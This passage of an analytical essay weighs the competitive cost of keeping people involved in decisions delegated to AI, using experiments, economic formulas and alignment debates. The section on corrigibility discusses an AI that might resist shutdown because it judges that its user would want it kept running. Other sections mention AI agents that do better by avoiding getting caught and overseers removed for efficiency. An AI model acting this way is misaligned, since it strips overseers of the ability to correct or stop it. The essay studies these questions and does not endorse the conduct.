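People seem more reluctant to give up a decision when more is at stake. In the Zurich experiment, people valued the right to decide more when the prizes were larger. In *The Tragedy of Algorithm Aversion*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2021) found that people rejected an algorithm more often when the story around a decision described serious consequences. They call this a tragedy because people turn down the better chance of success when it matters most. Incentives work in the other direction, since the Delaware bettors readily gave up control once it became expensive. Higher stakes can therefore both strengthen the wish to keep a decision and raise the cost of keeping it.

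Earlier studies by Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found widespread opposition to machines making moral decisions, even when the decisions turned out well. But those participants were mostly judging whether a machine should decide, and people can behave differently when they have to decide themselves. In *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026), participants faced a real choice between two donations. The default paid for a mosquito net for one child, and the alternative bought vitamin A supplements for seven. The researchers carried out one choice in ten. Before choosing, participants in one group could pass the decision to an AI, and those in another group could pass it to another participant. Those who passed it on never learned the outcome.

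In two studies with 5,639 people, participants delegated significantly more often when the delegate was an AI. Framing the choice as which donation to destroy, rather than which to give, did not change this. People also rated the AI's moral ability more highly when they could delegate to it, especially if the donation was real. Hüholt and Szech conclude that people talk themselves into trusting the AI because they want to be rid of the responsibility. On this account, q depends partly on what people want, and c can be negative. Someone who finds a decision painful may pay to hand it over, and may then justify doing so by citing the AI's good judgement.

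Experience with an AI does not necessarily make people delegate more to it. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants played competing firms over five rounds of repeated play and could use a pricing algorithm. Between 45% and 86% adopted it, depending on the round and the version of the game. Adoption started high and then fell, most of all where participants outsourced their prices altogether. They may have come to miss making the decision, or they may have found that the algorithm earned little against certain opponents.

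Some of the wish for control may be easy to satisfy. *Controllable Complementarity* (2025) studied 116 people working with an AI partner in a game about preparing and delivering dishes. Most preferred a partner with adjustable behaviour to one with fixed or hidden settings, and they also judged it more effective. They were content to let the AI do its share as long as they could tell it how to behave.

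### A price or a refusal

The 8% to 15% does not carry over directly to a business. It is a share of what a few small bets would earn in a session of about eighty minutes, and people who treat a $20 prize as play money may pay for control more freely than they would with a mortgage at stake. But the students may also have valued control less than a business owner would. The Delaware students gave up a say in how they earned some money that afternoon, whereas the sisters would give up much of what they think running a firm consists of. The experiment also had no neighbour whose business grows with every mistake, so it cannot show whether people would still pay after ten years of falling behind. And with a top prize of $20, it cannot distinguish a person who would pay $20 for control from one who would never sell it.

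That last difference matters most to a principal. Suppose the younger sister has a price. She keeps a decision only while the AI's advantage, q − p, is smaller than c, so she never loses more on a decision than making it herself is worth to her. If she keeps one decision in twenty and loses 10% of the return on each, and all decisions matter equally, the firm loses 0.5% of its return. The real figure may well be higher, because people often keep the important decisions. She needs honest estimates of p and q, which she can get by writing down her own choice and the AI's before either is carried out and comparing the results later. She should also expect to hand over more decisions as the AI improves, because q rises while c stays the same.

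Suppose the elder sister would keep interviewing no matter how much she lost by it. Her loss would grow without limit as the AI's lead over her widened. Better information would not change her mind, and it would be a mistake to treat her as a distrustful person who needs persuading. Whether she can sustain her refusal depends on what she refuses to delegate. A father who will not delegate the bedtime story loses half an hour of work, while a fund manager who insists on placing every trade by hand may lose the fund. If she stands to lose that much, she will need protection from competitors or a rule that binds them too.

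To find out how much each sister would give up for the interviews, they can ask each other whether they would keep them at a cost of 1% of profits, then 5%, then 20%, then the firm itself. They should answer separately. If they disagree, the firm can delegate to AI whatever only the younger sister wanted to keep, and seek protection only for what the elder will not give up at any price.

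## Deciding which of these values can wait until resources are secure

The elder sister will not give up the interviews for any amount of money, but she might agree to postpone them. The sisters could hand the whole firm to their AI for twenty years, as their neighbour has done, and go back to choosing their own staff once they are rich enough to afford a few bad hires. They would not fall behind in the meantime. The plan suits only deferrable values, which lose little when people pursue them after securing their resources, so the sisters need to know which of their values are deferrable.

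Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the long-term future, argued in 2012 that a civilisation can lose almost nothing by waiting to pursue its values. He imagines two civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading happy, interesting lives, while the Locusts want only to expand as fast as possible. One might expect the Locusts to end up with nearly everything, because they devote no resources to happiness.

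Shulman thinks the Eudaimonians would do almost as well as the Locusts, because they can also expand at nearly full speed and turn to happiness only after reaching the last galaxy within range. Their self-replicating probes would need to carry an instruction to do this, but any probe that settles the stars already needs an AI, star charts and a vast technical library. He suggests that the instruction might add a billionth to what the probes store and slow them by a trillionth. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, which is far less than either side would lose to stray meteorites. Instead of defining happiness, the instruction could be to obey later orders, so the Eudaimonians could keep deliberating while their probes settled the stars.

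The argument works only if the race ends. Shulman admits that if the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, any handicap would eventually be fatal, because faster probes would surround the slower ones. But the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, so there is a last galaxy to settle, and the reasons for haste weaken as it gets closer. When one reader remarked that Shulman's plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control, the reply was that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. The sisters have the second problem, which is harder. Their cabinet firm has no last customer, so they would have to pick a year to stop delegating everything and then keep to it, even though one more year of full delegation would always make them a little richer.

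The Eudaimonians would also have to defend what they had gained. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, treats competition with locust-like values as the hardest version of the problem. A reader of the talk put the chance that defence beats attack in space at about 80%, and so guessed that ignoring the Locusts would lose about 20% of the future's value. The numbers are a hunch, but the reasoning is sound, because if attackers have the advantage, the Eudaimonians can never safely turn from expansion to happiness.

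People who put off acting on their values until resources are secure have to make sure that whoever controls those resources later still shares those values, whether that is their older selves, their heirs or a better AI that replaces the present one. Checking takes time, and a competitor who doesn't care what its successors want can skip it. Some people already give to charity while young because they fear they will stop wanting to. Optimists answer that a civilisation able to take stars apart could check a new AI thoroughly with very little effort. That may eventually be true, but the waiting would happen earlier, when checking will still take a lot of time and resources and competitors will be in a hurry.

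### Thinking while the machines compete

In 2021 Christiano proposed separating deliberation from competition, so that people could wait without having to compete in the meantime. By deliberation he means thinking about what we want, learning from one another, settling disagreements and finding better ways to do these things. Competition includes making money, running political campaigns, advertising and fighting wars. It pushes people to become whoever can win and to delegate to whichever AI is available first, whereas deliberation lets them become who they want to be and delegate only when they trust an AI's judgement more than their own. Christiano fears that AI will speed up competition until it derails deliberation.

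Christiano's two characters, Alice and Bob, compete with each other and disagree about what they want. They could stop competing until they had worked it out. But the pause would have to cover economic growth as well as fighting, since growth could give one of them an advantage later, and everybody would have to keep the agreement. He thinks such a pause is uncertain and distant enough that people need something to rely on in the meantime.

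He suggests instead letting the competition continue but keeping it separate from the thinking. For example, Alice and Bob might each have an AI that makes money, fights if necessary and protects its principal while they think and talk at their own pace. When Alice has a clearer idea of what she wants, she tells her AI how to use the influence it has gathered, and Bob does the same. A pause is the special case in which the thinking finishes before the competition starts.

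People have always been able, to some extent, to put off deciding what they value by making a fortune first and asking afterwards what it was for, but decades of making it change them. If faithful AIs compete for Alice, she can stay out of the competition, and she would soon have little to contribute anyway. Her AI has to shelter her well enough that her conclusions do not depend on how the competition is going. If the AI is unfaithful, her best way to compete may be to empower it even though it seeks power for itself, and she ends up competing against it too. Christiano's underlying principle is that the answer to "what should we do?" should not depend on which AI design makes the most money.

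Christiano expects explosive growth and something close to technological maturity, likely within 50 to 100 years, but he also expects many people to go on living recognisable lives, raising children and changing gradually. He regards these people as the main line of human history, while many others who foresee rapid change assume they will soon be irrelevant. Without claiming that theirs is the best possible life, he thinks they matter because they still have to decide what all the new resources are for, and because the moral change we have most reason to trust comes from people talking, adjusting their norms and bringing up children who adjust them again. Technology might soon make a person much cleverer in an afternoon, but people can refuse it. He thinks humanity may one day hand these decisions to AIs, though only when those AIs no longer seem alien to it.

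This is attractive, but it assumes that AIs will protect everyone's position while people deliberate. A reader asked Christiano whether biological humans would have enough time before space settlement began. He conceded that the decade or more he had imagined, perhaps a whole generation, might not be realistic. His best guess, which he did not consider very likely, was that some people would take years or decades to decide, and that others would have agreed early on to limit how much the slower people lost by waiting. So even in Christiano's account, people who deliberate slowly seem to need such an agreement as well as good AIs.

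### What can wait and what cannot

A rough calculation helps to sort values. Suppose that waiting would leave a principal with m times the resources she would otherwise have had, and that a share s of what she values would survive the wait. If the rest of the good grows in proportion to what she spends on it, waiting pays when

s × m > 1.

Wealth for descendants has an s close to one. A couple who want their great-grandchildren to have land and an education lose hardly anything if an AI manages the money now and the great-grandchildren choose the land. Much of what large foundations and national savings funds do is similar. But a charity that treats sick children can't wait, because a larger hospital in 2060 will not help the children who are ill today.

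Goods that depend on living people and particular dates have an s close to zero, and no m makes up for it. The father who reads the bedtime story cannot save the stories up until his daughter is thirty, however rich he has become. The best man's speech is of no use after the wedding. Many values fall in between. The sisters can run a cabinet firm at sixty-five, and it may be better than the one they would have had at forty-five, but they will have missed running one at that age. They may also have become worse at judging recruits, and some of the craftsmen they would have liked to work with will have retired.

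Limits on how people acquire resources cannot wait until those resources are secure. If the sisters drop their father's supplier so that they can afford loyalty later, they have already been disloyal. Finding him in twenty years and paying him a pension would be decent, but it would be an apology. The formula does not apply here, because the refusal rules out the very steps that would produce m. George, Williams's unemployed chemist, likewise cannot make weapons for ten years so that he can afford to refuse afterwards.

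Whether deliberation can wait depends on how well it is shielded in the meantime. Citizens can hold a referendum on their constitution in ten years instead of now, provided that the interim government does nothing they cannot undo and nobody spends those years manipulating their opinions. The same condition applies to the sisters' decision about closing a workshop. If their AI sells the building while they wait, they have nothing left to decide. They can tell it to avoid irreversible steps, but a rival's AI will take such steps whenever they are advantageous, so this instruction lowers m. That makes the calculation less favourable than it first looks, and s may also be lower than people expect, for several reasons.

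### How waiting goes wrong

Alice and Bob need to talk to each other, because people change their minds for good reasons largely by hearing from others who know different things. But Bob can also use these conversations to mislead Alice, by choosing what to tell her or playing on her fears. He has a motive to become cleverer faster than she does, which spoils her plan to take things slowly. Christiano had already described in 2019 how, if an AI protects Alice and aims for whatever she wants, a rival can redirect it by changing what she wants, without defeating the AI or hurting her. He thought people would accept physical isolation from danger more readily than being cut off from one another.

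Alice and Bob could deliberate apart, perhaps for a very long time, but either might turn hostile in the meantime, and reuniting would be difficult. They could also agree early on to avoid certain kinds of manipulation, and whole societies might do the same. Christiano offers these as possibilities and does not expect any of them to separate competition from deliberation completely.

Waiting can also prevent bargains. Before the contest, neither Alice nor Bob knows who will win, so both would be willing to promise that the winner will treat the loser with respect. But their AIs keep competing at full speed while they talk at a comfortable pace, and it may become obvious that Alice has won before they agree on anything. She then has much less reason to promise. A hurried agreement might save the bargain, but it could commit them to something they would have rejected with more thought. Christiano's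 suggestions, which he calls pretty weird, include hiding the result from both of them until they agree and dividing the resources later according to a careful prediction of what they would have agreed to without knowing who won.

South Africa's constitution is a less exotic precedent. In 1993, before the first democratic election, the negotiating parties adopted 34 principles that any permanent constitution would have to respect. An elected assembly then had two years to write the text, and the Constitutional Court sent back its first version for failing to meet some of the principles. The parties settled the minimum requirements quickly and left the rest for later. But they had a fair idea of who would win the election, so it was only partly a bargain made in ignorance.

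Competition may also have been doing some good. Christiano describes three people who would ordinarily lose influence, gradually, to more sensible ones. The first never thinks about what her resources are for. The second belongs to a community with such bad habits of reasoning that it keeps getting facts wrong. The third is careless and will sooner or later build a dangerous AI or lose his mind. If AIs look after everyone's share regardless, all three keep their influence and may devote much of the world's wealth to projects nobody really likes. Christiano has no settled view, but he wonders about allowing safer kinds of competition, such as countries competing to be good places to live. He also suggests that careful people would notice which of their choices would lose in an open contest and ask themselves whether they still approve of them.

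Wei Dai worries about this more. In Wei Dai's account, modern standards of inquiry began in the European Enlightenment and spread largely because countries wanted to avoid conquest or match their neighbours' living standards. Without that pressure, beliefs might drift as clothing fashions do, since people hold them partly to impress one another. Wei Dai guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by more than half. Christiano guessed a loss of about 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% from harder failures. He thought competition might halve the first loss but would mostly not prevent the second. Neither had data for these figures. Christiano also said he saw little evidence that societies backslide permanently, and Wei Dai granted that such evidence would be hard to find.

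*Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop* traces human values to competition, through the evolutionary struggle that produced complex life. If that is right, competition is not simply a threat to what we care about. But it produced those values among creatures that needed one another and were roughly equal in strength. AIs that outclass their principals would compete under quite different conditions, and we cannot assume that the result would be as congenial.

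The sisters may be more familiar with another danger, which is that people adopt simple measures in place of what they cared about. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes this in *Value Capture*. It begins when someone's values are rich and subtle, or still forming, and her surroundings present her with an explicit, usually numerical version of them. That version comes to dominate her reasoning, and she doesn't adapt it to her own circumstances. Nguyen tells of a relative who had looked forward to a long European holiday with two old friends. The friends wore FitBits, and they refused to go to the opera because it involved too few steps and cancelled dinners when they were short of their daily step goal.

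Nguyen finds the same thing on a larger scale in the work of the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied what happened after *US News & World Report* began to rank American law schools. Before that, applicants often had to work out what they wanted from a legal career, because schools had different missions. Afterwards most seemed to want the highest-ranked school that would take them. Schools that kept a distinctive mission, such as serving poor local communities, fell in the rankings and lost donations and applicants, and most gave it up. Nguyen distinguishes administrators, who may have responded to incentives while still regretting the loss of the old mission, from students, many of whom came to care about the rank itself.

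Someone who gathers influence now to use for her values later is prone to value capture. Influence that can serve many purposes represents none of hers in particular, and it is easy to count when it takes the form of money. The sisters could spend twenty years reading a report with a profit figure at the top. Nguyen does not discuss AI, but describes a form of capture that would fit this case, in which people describe their values as before but rely on the measure when they apply them. The sisters would still say that they cared about good work and loyal staff, but they would have come to judge a good year by its profit.

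Using a measure is harmless as long as people keep checking it against their fuller values and drop it when it stops serving them. But checking requires experience of living by those values. Nguyen, following the philosopher Elijah Millgram, thinks we learn what suits us by living according to a value for a while and noticing whether we are absorbed or bored. When Nguyen took up rock climbing, trying to master harder and harder climbs was miserable, but looking for elegant ones brought happiness. A principal who has put her values aside for twenty years has no recent experience of this kind to go by. This is a strong reason to keep a few interviews going throughout the wait, even if they are done badly, so that the sisters can tell whether they still want them.

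Nguyen does not think value capture is always a bad trade, since a common measure helps people work together on problems such as carbon emissions. But someone who postpones her values may never realize she has made that trade. By the twentieth year she may feel content and see no reason to stop.

### Whether an AI can respect its user and still win

Even if the sisters avoid all this, their AI has to compete well while doing what they want. Wei Dai saw a tension between the two in the comments on Christiano's 2019 post. It arises because people make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not, such as overlooking useful resources and failing to understand complicated plans. An AI that defers to its user's present wishes inherits these mistakes, so it will plan worse than an AI that works out what she is really after and pursues it with all its skill. Competitors whose AIs don't defer this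 way can exploit the difference. The trait that creates this disadvantage is corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it or switch it off, which people want for safety.

Christiano answered that he had in mind broader wishes than "Start a car company, I hear those are profitable", more like an instruction to make money and make sure the user stays in control of it. The AI can choose the means, including ones its user would never have thought of. Even if it knew nothing else about her, it could look for a plan that would be useful for many different long-term goals.

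Wei Dai replied that Christiano's earlier writings had described much narrower wishes, such as fixing a particular bug or arranging an appointment. He suspected that Christiano was using narrow wishes to argue that the AI would be safe and broad ones to argue that it would be competitive. Christiano said that those passages mostly concerned a step in training, and that the main distinction was between what a person says she wants and what she would want on reflection. She often cannot tell whether she is in control of a situation, so her wish to be in control makes sense only if it means control as she would judge it with better information. By "short-term" he meant wishes about the near future, not hasty ones. Another participant was confused and listed six things that "short" and "long" might mean, and Wei Dai shared the confusion.

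The clarification answered part of the objection but raised another. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who had defined corrigibility earlier, wanted a machine that would let its makers shut it down. Wei Dai asked what would happen if the AI concluded that its user, on reflection, would want it to keep running. It would then resist when she tried to shut it down. Christiano granted that people might, on reflection, prefer an AI that does not always submit to correction, but added that it might be wise to enforce submission anyway, in case the AI was wrong.

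Wei Dai ended the exchange with an example from chess. A person playing against a superhuman AI might see that it is taking the better positions, but knowing this would not help unless they handed every move to an AI of their own that plays only to win. Christiano had just said that he would have little time to continue and might be missing something, and he did not answer the example.

A user who cares only about coming out of the competition with influence and staying in charge afterwards can let an AI make every decision in the meantime without losing anything she values. Christiano recommends roughly this, and it works for her provided the AI really does hand back what it wins.

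The sisters value the interviews partly for the sake of doing them, so an AI that served their reflective wishes would leave the interviews to them, even if the firm did less well as a result. If it took the interviews away because it judged that they would want this on reflection, they could not easily tell whether it had understood them better than they understood themselves or had simply taken over the firm. Christiano's distinction between present and reflective wishes does not remove Wei Dai's tension in this case.

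Experiments could help show how much an AI gives up by deferring, but researchers have barely started. Max Harms of MIRI, who proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in October 2025 that essentially no empirical work had followed from the idea, that there were no benchmarks for it, and that nobody had trained a model to try it out.

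## Estimating the price of keeping people involved

Without such experiments, the sisters cannot look up what their interviews will cost them, but they can estimate the cost under different assumptions. Four short formulas cover most of the calculation. Hardly anyone has tried to measure the inputs, so they have to be invented, and the results are better for comparing situations than for making predictions.

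### Losing once and falling behind every year

Suppose a group controls 99% of all influence and a rival controls 1%. The group gives up a fifth of what it has, once, perhaps by pausing to decide what it wants, and afterwards both grow at the same rate. The group then has 79.2 units for every unit the rival has, or about 98.8% of the total. Its members are a fifth poorer, which they may mind a great deal, but the rival is no threat to them. If one of two equal firms gave up a fifth of its capital once and both then grew at the same rate, it would hold 44% of their combined capital and stay there.

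A handicap that recurs every year behaves quite differently. Let d be the growth gap, the number of percentage points by which the rival outgrows the group each year, written as a decimal. The odds are the group's influence divided by the rival's, and after t years

odds = starting odds × exp(−d × t).

Odds of 99 to 1 become even when d × t reaches ln 99, about 4.6. This takes about 230 years with a gap of 2 points a year, and about 23 years with a gap of 20 points.

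A few hours of interviewing can create a gap of 20 points if everything else is growing fast enough. If a principal's scruples cost her a tenth of her return, she loses half a point a year when returns are 5% and 20 points when they are 200%. Some people expect AI to bring growth that fast. She would then fall as far behind in a couple of decades as she used to in nine centuries, and would have much less time to notice and respond.

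By this formula, the younger sister loses little at present. If she gives up 0.5% of the firm's return, as in the earlier example, and the return is 10% a year, the gap is 0.05 percentage points. After twenty years the firm would be about 1% smaller than the neighbour's. The elder sister sets no limit on the return she will give up by refusing, so her gap may widen as the AI improves. If it starts at zero and grows by 0.1 percentage points each year, the firm would be 18% smaller than the neighbour's after twenty years and 71% smaller after fifty.

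A gap can also close. If it starts at 2 points and halves every ten years, the total handicap stays finite however long the competition lasts, and a group that began at 99 to 1 never falls below about 74 to 1. The long-run outcome depends on the sum of the yearly gaps, and a one-off loss is a case in which that sum stops growing early.

The sisters could also make up for a gap by spending less. If their firm is worth $1 million, a gap of 2 points is $20,000 a year, which they could cover by paying themselves that much less. But the neighbour may be frugal too, and nobody can cover a gap of 20 points for long by cutting back on things like holidays.

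### Work that has to wait for people

The growth formula takes the gap as given. One way to estimate it is to ask how much slower a firm becomes when some of its work waits for people. In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, applies his law to people working with AI. If people keep a share h of the original working time, and AI does the rest a times faster, then

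speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/a).

Take a job that used to last 100 hours, of which people keep five. An AI that works a hundred times faster finishes the other 95 in 0.95 hours, so the job takes 5.95 hours and goes about 17 times faster. If people keep only one hour, it goes about 50 times faster. Repeating the sum for slower and faster AIs gives these speed-ups:

| AI's speed advantage | People keep 5% | People keep 1% | People keep nothing |
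|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 100 | 17 | 50 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 91 | 1,000 |

With an AI that works twice as fast as they do, the sisters hardly notice the hours they keep for themselves. With one that works a hundred times faster, the neighbour finishes in about a sixth of their time. Further improvements in AI help the sisters little, because their speed-up can never exceed 1/h, or 20 when they keep 5% of the work. People who find today that keeping a few decisions puts them at no disadvantage are probably right, but they can't conclude that this will remain true as AI improves.

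It is also easy to underestimate h, because it measures working time and a single decision, such as whether to close a workshop, can take a fortnight's discussion. Liang divides the human effort into specifying what is wanted, checking the result, correcting errors and breaking the job into pieces. In one of Liang's simulations, which also run on assumed inputs, people had to specify only a tenth of the decisions, but checking and correcting brought their total effort to almost four times that of specifying alone. Liang had in mind decisions that the AI cannot predict. The sisters want to make some that it could predict, and they would still have to read the files to do so.

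The formula overstates the delay in other respects, though, because it assumes that all other work stops while people think. If the sisters' AI can build ordinary kitchens while they consider a recruit, they lose time only on the work that depends on the recruit. Liang mentions Gustafson's law, a well-known response to Amdahl, according to which extra processors can do more work in the same time even when they can't finish a given job sooner.

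Much work also includes waiting that neither people nor AI can shorten. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, suggests that AIs might think a million times faster than people, based on a loose comparison between microprocessors and neurons. A cabinet firm can't speed up that much, because it still has to wait for glue to dry. If a fifth of the original time goes on drying, deliveries and other waiting, the neighbour's hundredfold AI makes her only 4.8 times faster, and the sisters, who keep another 5% for themselves, become 3.9 times faster. They take about a quarter longer than she does, whereas they took six times as long under the simpler formula. They may lose no time if they hold the interviews while the glue dries.

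AI research has similar waits. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats scarce human labour as one possible bottleneck, which would appear if AI agents could help with only some parts of the research. Computing power for experiments and training is another. If an experiment takes a week to run, a researcher who spends an afternoon of that week thinking does not delay the work.

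Amdahl's law has one more strict assumption, that a shortage of one kind of work cannot be made good with more of another. In practice the sisters could partly make up for slow hiring with better designs or cheaper timber. Economists measure how far this is possible with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero when work follows a fixed recipe. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, builds it into a model of AI research in which L researchers work alongside AI, and AI can do a share α of the tasks. However much computing power there is, research output cannot exceed

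L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

When σ is zero, this is L/(1 − α), the same ceiling as in Amdahl's law, so if people keep 5% of the tasks, output can rise at most twentyfold. With the σ of 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for AI research, the ceiling is about 2,200-fold.

Below the ceiling, the output an organisation loses by keeping people involved also depends sharply on how much AI labour is available. If AI supplies a hundred times as much labour as the people do, Tadepalli's formula implies that an organisation that keeps 5% of its tasks for people produces about 91 times what the people could produce alone. An organisation that keeps none produces 101 times, so keeping the 5% reduces output by about a tenth. With a thousand times as much AI labour, the figures are about 515 and 1,001, a loss of roughly half. The gap continues to widen as AI labour increases further.

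No one knows the right σ for making cabinets, practising law or running a ministry, and the result depends heavily on it. In Tadepalli's model, people also keep certain tasks because AI cannot yet do them, and that share shrinks as AI improves. Tadepalli asks when AI research could keep accelerating without more people or computers. This requires both that AI become more efficient quickly enough and that the tasks only people can do shrink quickly enough. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulations. If a developer permanently reserved a fixed share of research for people, the second condition would fail and its progress would eventually slow, even in cases where a rival's progress kept accelerating.

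The model covers a single developer, so the comparison with a rival is an extrapolation. Models of the whole economy help even less at present. *GATE* (2025), which estimates how AI automation affects growth, uses one constant number to represent how human and AI labour depend on each other. It leaves out rules that reserve work such as judging for people, although it mentions them as a possible addition. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives a useful definition of a bottleneck. For output to grow without limit, either the amount of a bottleneck task must also grow without limit, or the value of doing a little more of it must. The second case applies to the sisters' attention. Each hour of it would be worth more to the firm every year, so the firm would give up more for each hour they spend on an interview that the AI could have conducted.

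### How much a small lead decides

Being slower or poorer than a rival matters more in some contests than in others. The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple formula for contests in which effort raises the chance of winning without guaranteeing it. If one side puts in x and the other y, the first side wins with probability

x^r / (x^r + y^r).

The exponent r sets how decisive the contest is. When r is 1, the contest works like a raffle, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. When r is very large, whoever does slightly more almost always wins, as in an auction.

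Suppose the sisters manage 80% of the neighbour's effort. They win 44% of the time if r is 1, 25% if r is 5 and 1% if r is 20. At 95% of her effort, they would win nearly half the time if r is 1, but only about a quarter of the time if r is 20.

The formula can be combined with Amdahl's law by treating speed as effort. If the AI is a hundred times as fast as people and the sisters keep 1% of the work for people, they run at about half the neighbour's speed. They would win a third of the contests if r were 1 and about 3% if r were 5. If they kept 5% of the work, they would win about one contest in seven even if r were 1. So the competitive disadvantage of keeping 1% of the decisions for people can't be estimated well without knowing how fast the AI is and how decisive the contest is.

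The number of contests also matters. A firm that bids for two hundred kitchens a year with a 44% chance of each will win about 88 and can plan around that, but a firm with the same chance in a single contest that decides its survival has a 56% chance of failing. Prizes also add to the winner's resources for the next round, so a loss in a Tullock contest can turn into a growth gap. A principal can roughly estimate r from past contests by checking how often the side that did less still won. That probably happens often in kitchen fitting and rarely in high-speed securities trading.

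### Subtracting the mistakes that people catch

People sometimes catch errors, so the price of involving them is the cost of their time and slowness minus the losses they prevent. The calculations above left out those prevented losses. If people prevent more than they cost, the price is negative and the restrained principal gains a competitive advantage.

Small error rates add up over long jobs. Liang gives the example of an AI that gets each step right 99% of the time. It completes a 100-step job correctly only 36.6% of the time if errors are independent and nobody corrects them. If a person checks the work every 22 steps, the AI has about an 80% chance of getting each stretch right, and the person can fix any mistakes before they spread. That takes four or five checks, which may be worth the effort unless the AI learns to catch its own mistakes.

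The growth formula can account for rare disasters. Suppose full delegation carries a 3% chance each year of an error that destroys half the firm. This lowers long-run growth by 0.03 × ln 2, or about 2.1 percentage points a year. If the sisters' checks lower growth by 2 points a year and prevent every such error, the sisters grow about 0.1 points a year faster than they would under full delegation. If the checks catch only half the errors, the sisters grow about 1 point a year slower. People also make mistakes, which reduce the benefit of the checks, and the sisters' interviews may well lead to more bad recruits than they prevent.

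A sensible full delegator would do the same calculation and keep people wherever they prevent more in losses than they cost. The sisters would gain on her only if she misjudged the risk, which is quite possible. Hendrycks describes firms whose overseers check carefully at first, find nothing to correct for months or years, and are then removed for efficiency. A 3% yearly risk would usually cause no incident for a decade or two, long enough to conclude that the checks are a waste of money.

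The benefit from checking may not last either. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI erodes the abilities overseers need. Their position paper does not estimate the size of the decline. If they are right, the sisters will catch fewer errors over time while the AI makes fewer, and both trends will raise the net price. Keeping some real practice, as Mitchell and colleagues recommend, slows the first trend but takes time.

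Some of the benefit of checking also goes to other people. The sisters pay for their checks in full, but their neighbour shares the benefit. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (Hila, 2026) models the choice between trusting an AI's output and verifying it. Delegating may be sensible for each user, but when everybody does it, the standards of knowledge they all rely on get worse, as in a prisoner's dilemma. The argument is theoretical, but it gives a reason to think that a principal who counts only her own savings will check too little.

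### Whether costly pursuits survive in the long run

When the net price stays positive, the growth formula seems to imply that any gap, however small, eventually brings the odds arbitrarily close to zero. Nick Bostrom describes this kind of outcome in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagines a population of software minds that can copy themselves. Some spend part of their resources on things people tend to value, such as art, games, friendship and conversation, while others spend everything on earning more and making more copies. The second group grows faster and becomes almost the whole population. In a related scenario, the minds hand over one mental function after another to efficient specialist programs, until a flourishing economy contains no conscious beings. Bostrom presents these as dangers rather than forecasts, and thinks that under some conditions only a single world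 authority could avert them.

Hendrycks applies the same reasoning to AI that firms and governments are already adopting. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later ones resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. Hendrycks argues that AIs will meet all three conditions, and that an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" will tend to do better than one told "don't break the law", because it has more options. Hendrycks also argues that companies and countries that resist handing over decisions will "simply be outcompeted". The three conditions fit principals as well, since they differ in how much they delegate, mostly keep their habits or copy successful rivals, and grow at different rates. Copying a rival doesn't harm the principal who does it, but the practice of keeping people involved still disappears, as it might if the sisters kept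 their firm by becoming like their neighbour.

Assadi's *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* describes how farming replaced hunting and gathering. Early farmers were worse nourished and had more disease than foragers, but a given area of land fed more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. The change took thousands of years, and hardly anyone would have chosen the result. A competitive advantage that takes this long to prevail can be tiny. A group outnumbered 99 to 1 that grows a tenth of a percentage point faster each year draws even in about 4,600 years.

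Many costly practices show no sign of dying out in the modern world, but Assadi suspects that this may be temporary. Assadi's example is that many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer. Such practices can survive now because most people live well above subsistence and can afford some inefficiency, and because technology changes too quickly for selection to eliminate inefficient practices at one stage before the next begins. If income per person stopped growing or technology settled down, selection could eliminate them. Strong coordination could still prevent this, as could a lasting advantage for defenders, which would let a community ignore its competitors.

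Beren Millidge's keynote, which traced human values to competition, also makes the best short case against the pessimists, though it mainly argues against Scott Alexander's essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Plankton live in nearly uniform water and compete about as fiercely as anything can, yet no single perfect species has replaced all the others. Millidge gives several reasons. The returns to any one ability diminish, and energy spent on one trait is not available for another, which favours specialists. Each species also creates opportunities for others. And when one species becomes very common, the rest gain by adapting to it, which reduces its advantage.

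Millidge also thinks that competition rewards cooperation, and with it many of the values that people fear losing, such as kindness, loyalty and anger at cheats. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) offers some support for this. It reviews studies in which people cooperated more after handing their choices to autonomous agents with fixed limits, because they could no longer change course on impulse. But this is an advantage of delegating, so it is evidence that cooperation will survive, not that people like the sisters will.

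The two sides disagree mainly about whether the growth gap lasts. Bostrom and Hendrycks need it to stay above zero even after the restrained have become rare, for long enough that the yearly gaps add up. Millidge needs it to disappear at some point, either because the pursuit that slows growth turns out to bring benefits that make up for it, or because it becomes easier to sustain when fewer people share it. Suppose that restrained cabinet firms lose 2 points a year when they hold half the market, but nothing once they are down to a tenth, because a tenth of customers want a kitchen from a firm that people run. Their share then falls towards a tenth and stays there. Carlsmith gives another reason to doubt that a single number can settle the question. Competitiveness may have no fixed ranking, just as a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

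Neither side has measured the gap. Millidge argues convincingly that fierce competition doesn't make everything the same. But variety among plankton doesn't protect any particular species, and a world with many kinds of AI could still have no room for decisions made at human speed. Millidge also concedes that AIs may calculate well enough to need no general values. The pessimists' arithmetic is correct, but it depends on the gap lasting for centuries, which is a strong assumption about people who can change their rules, save more or move to another trade.

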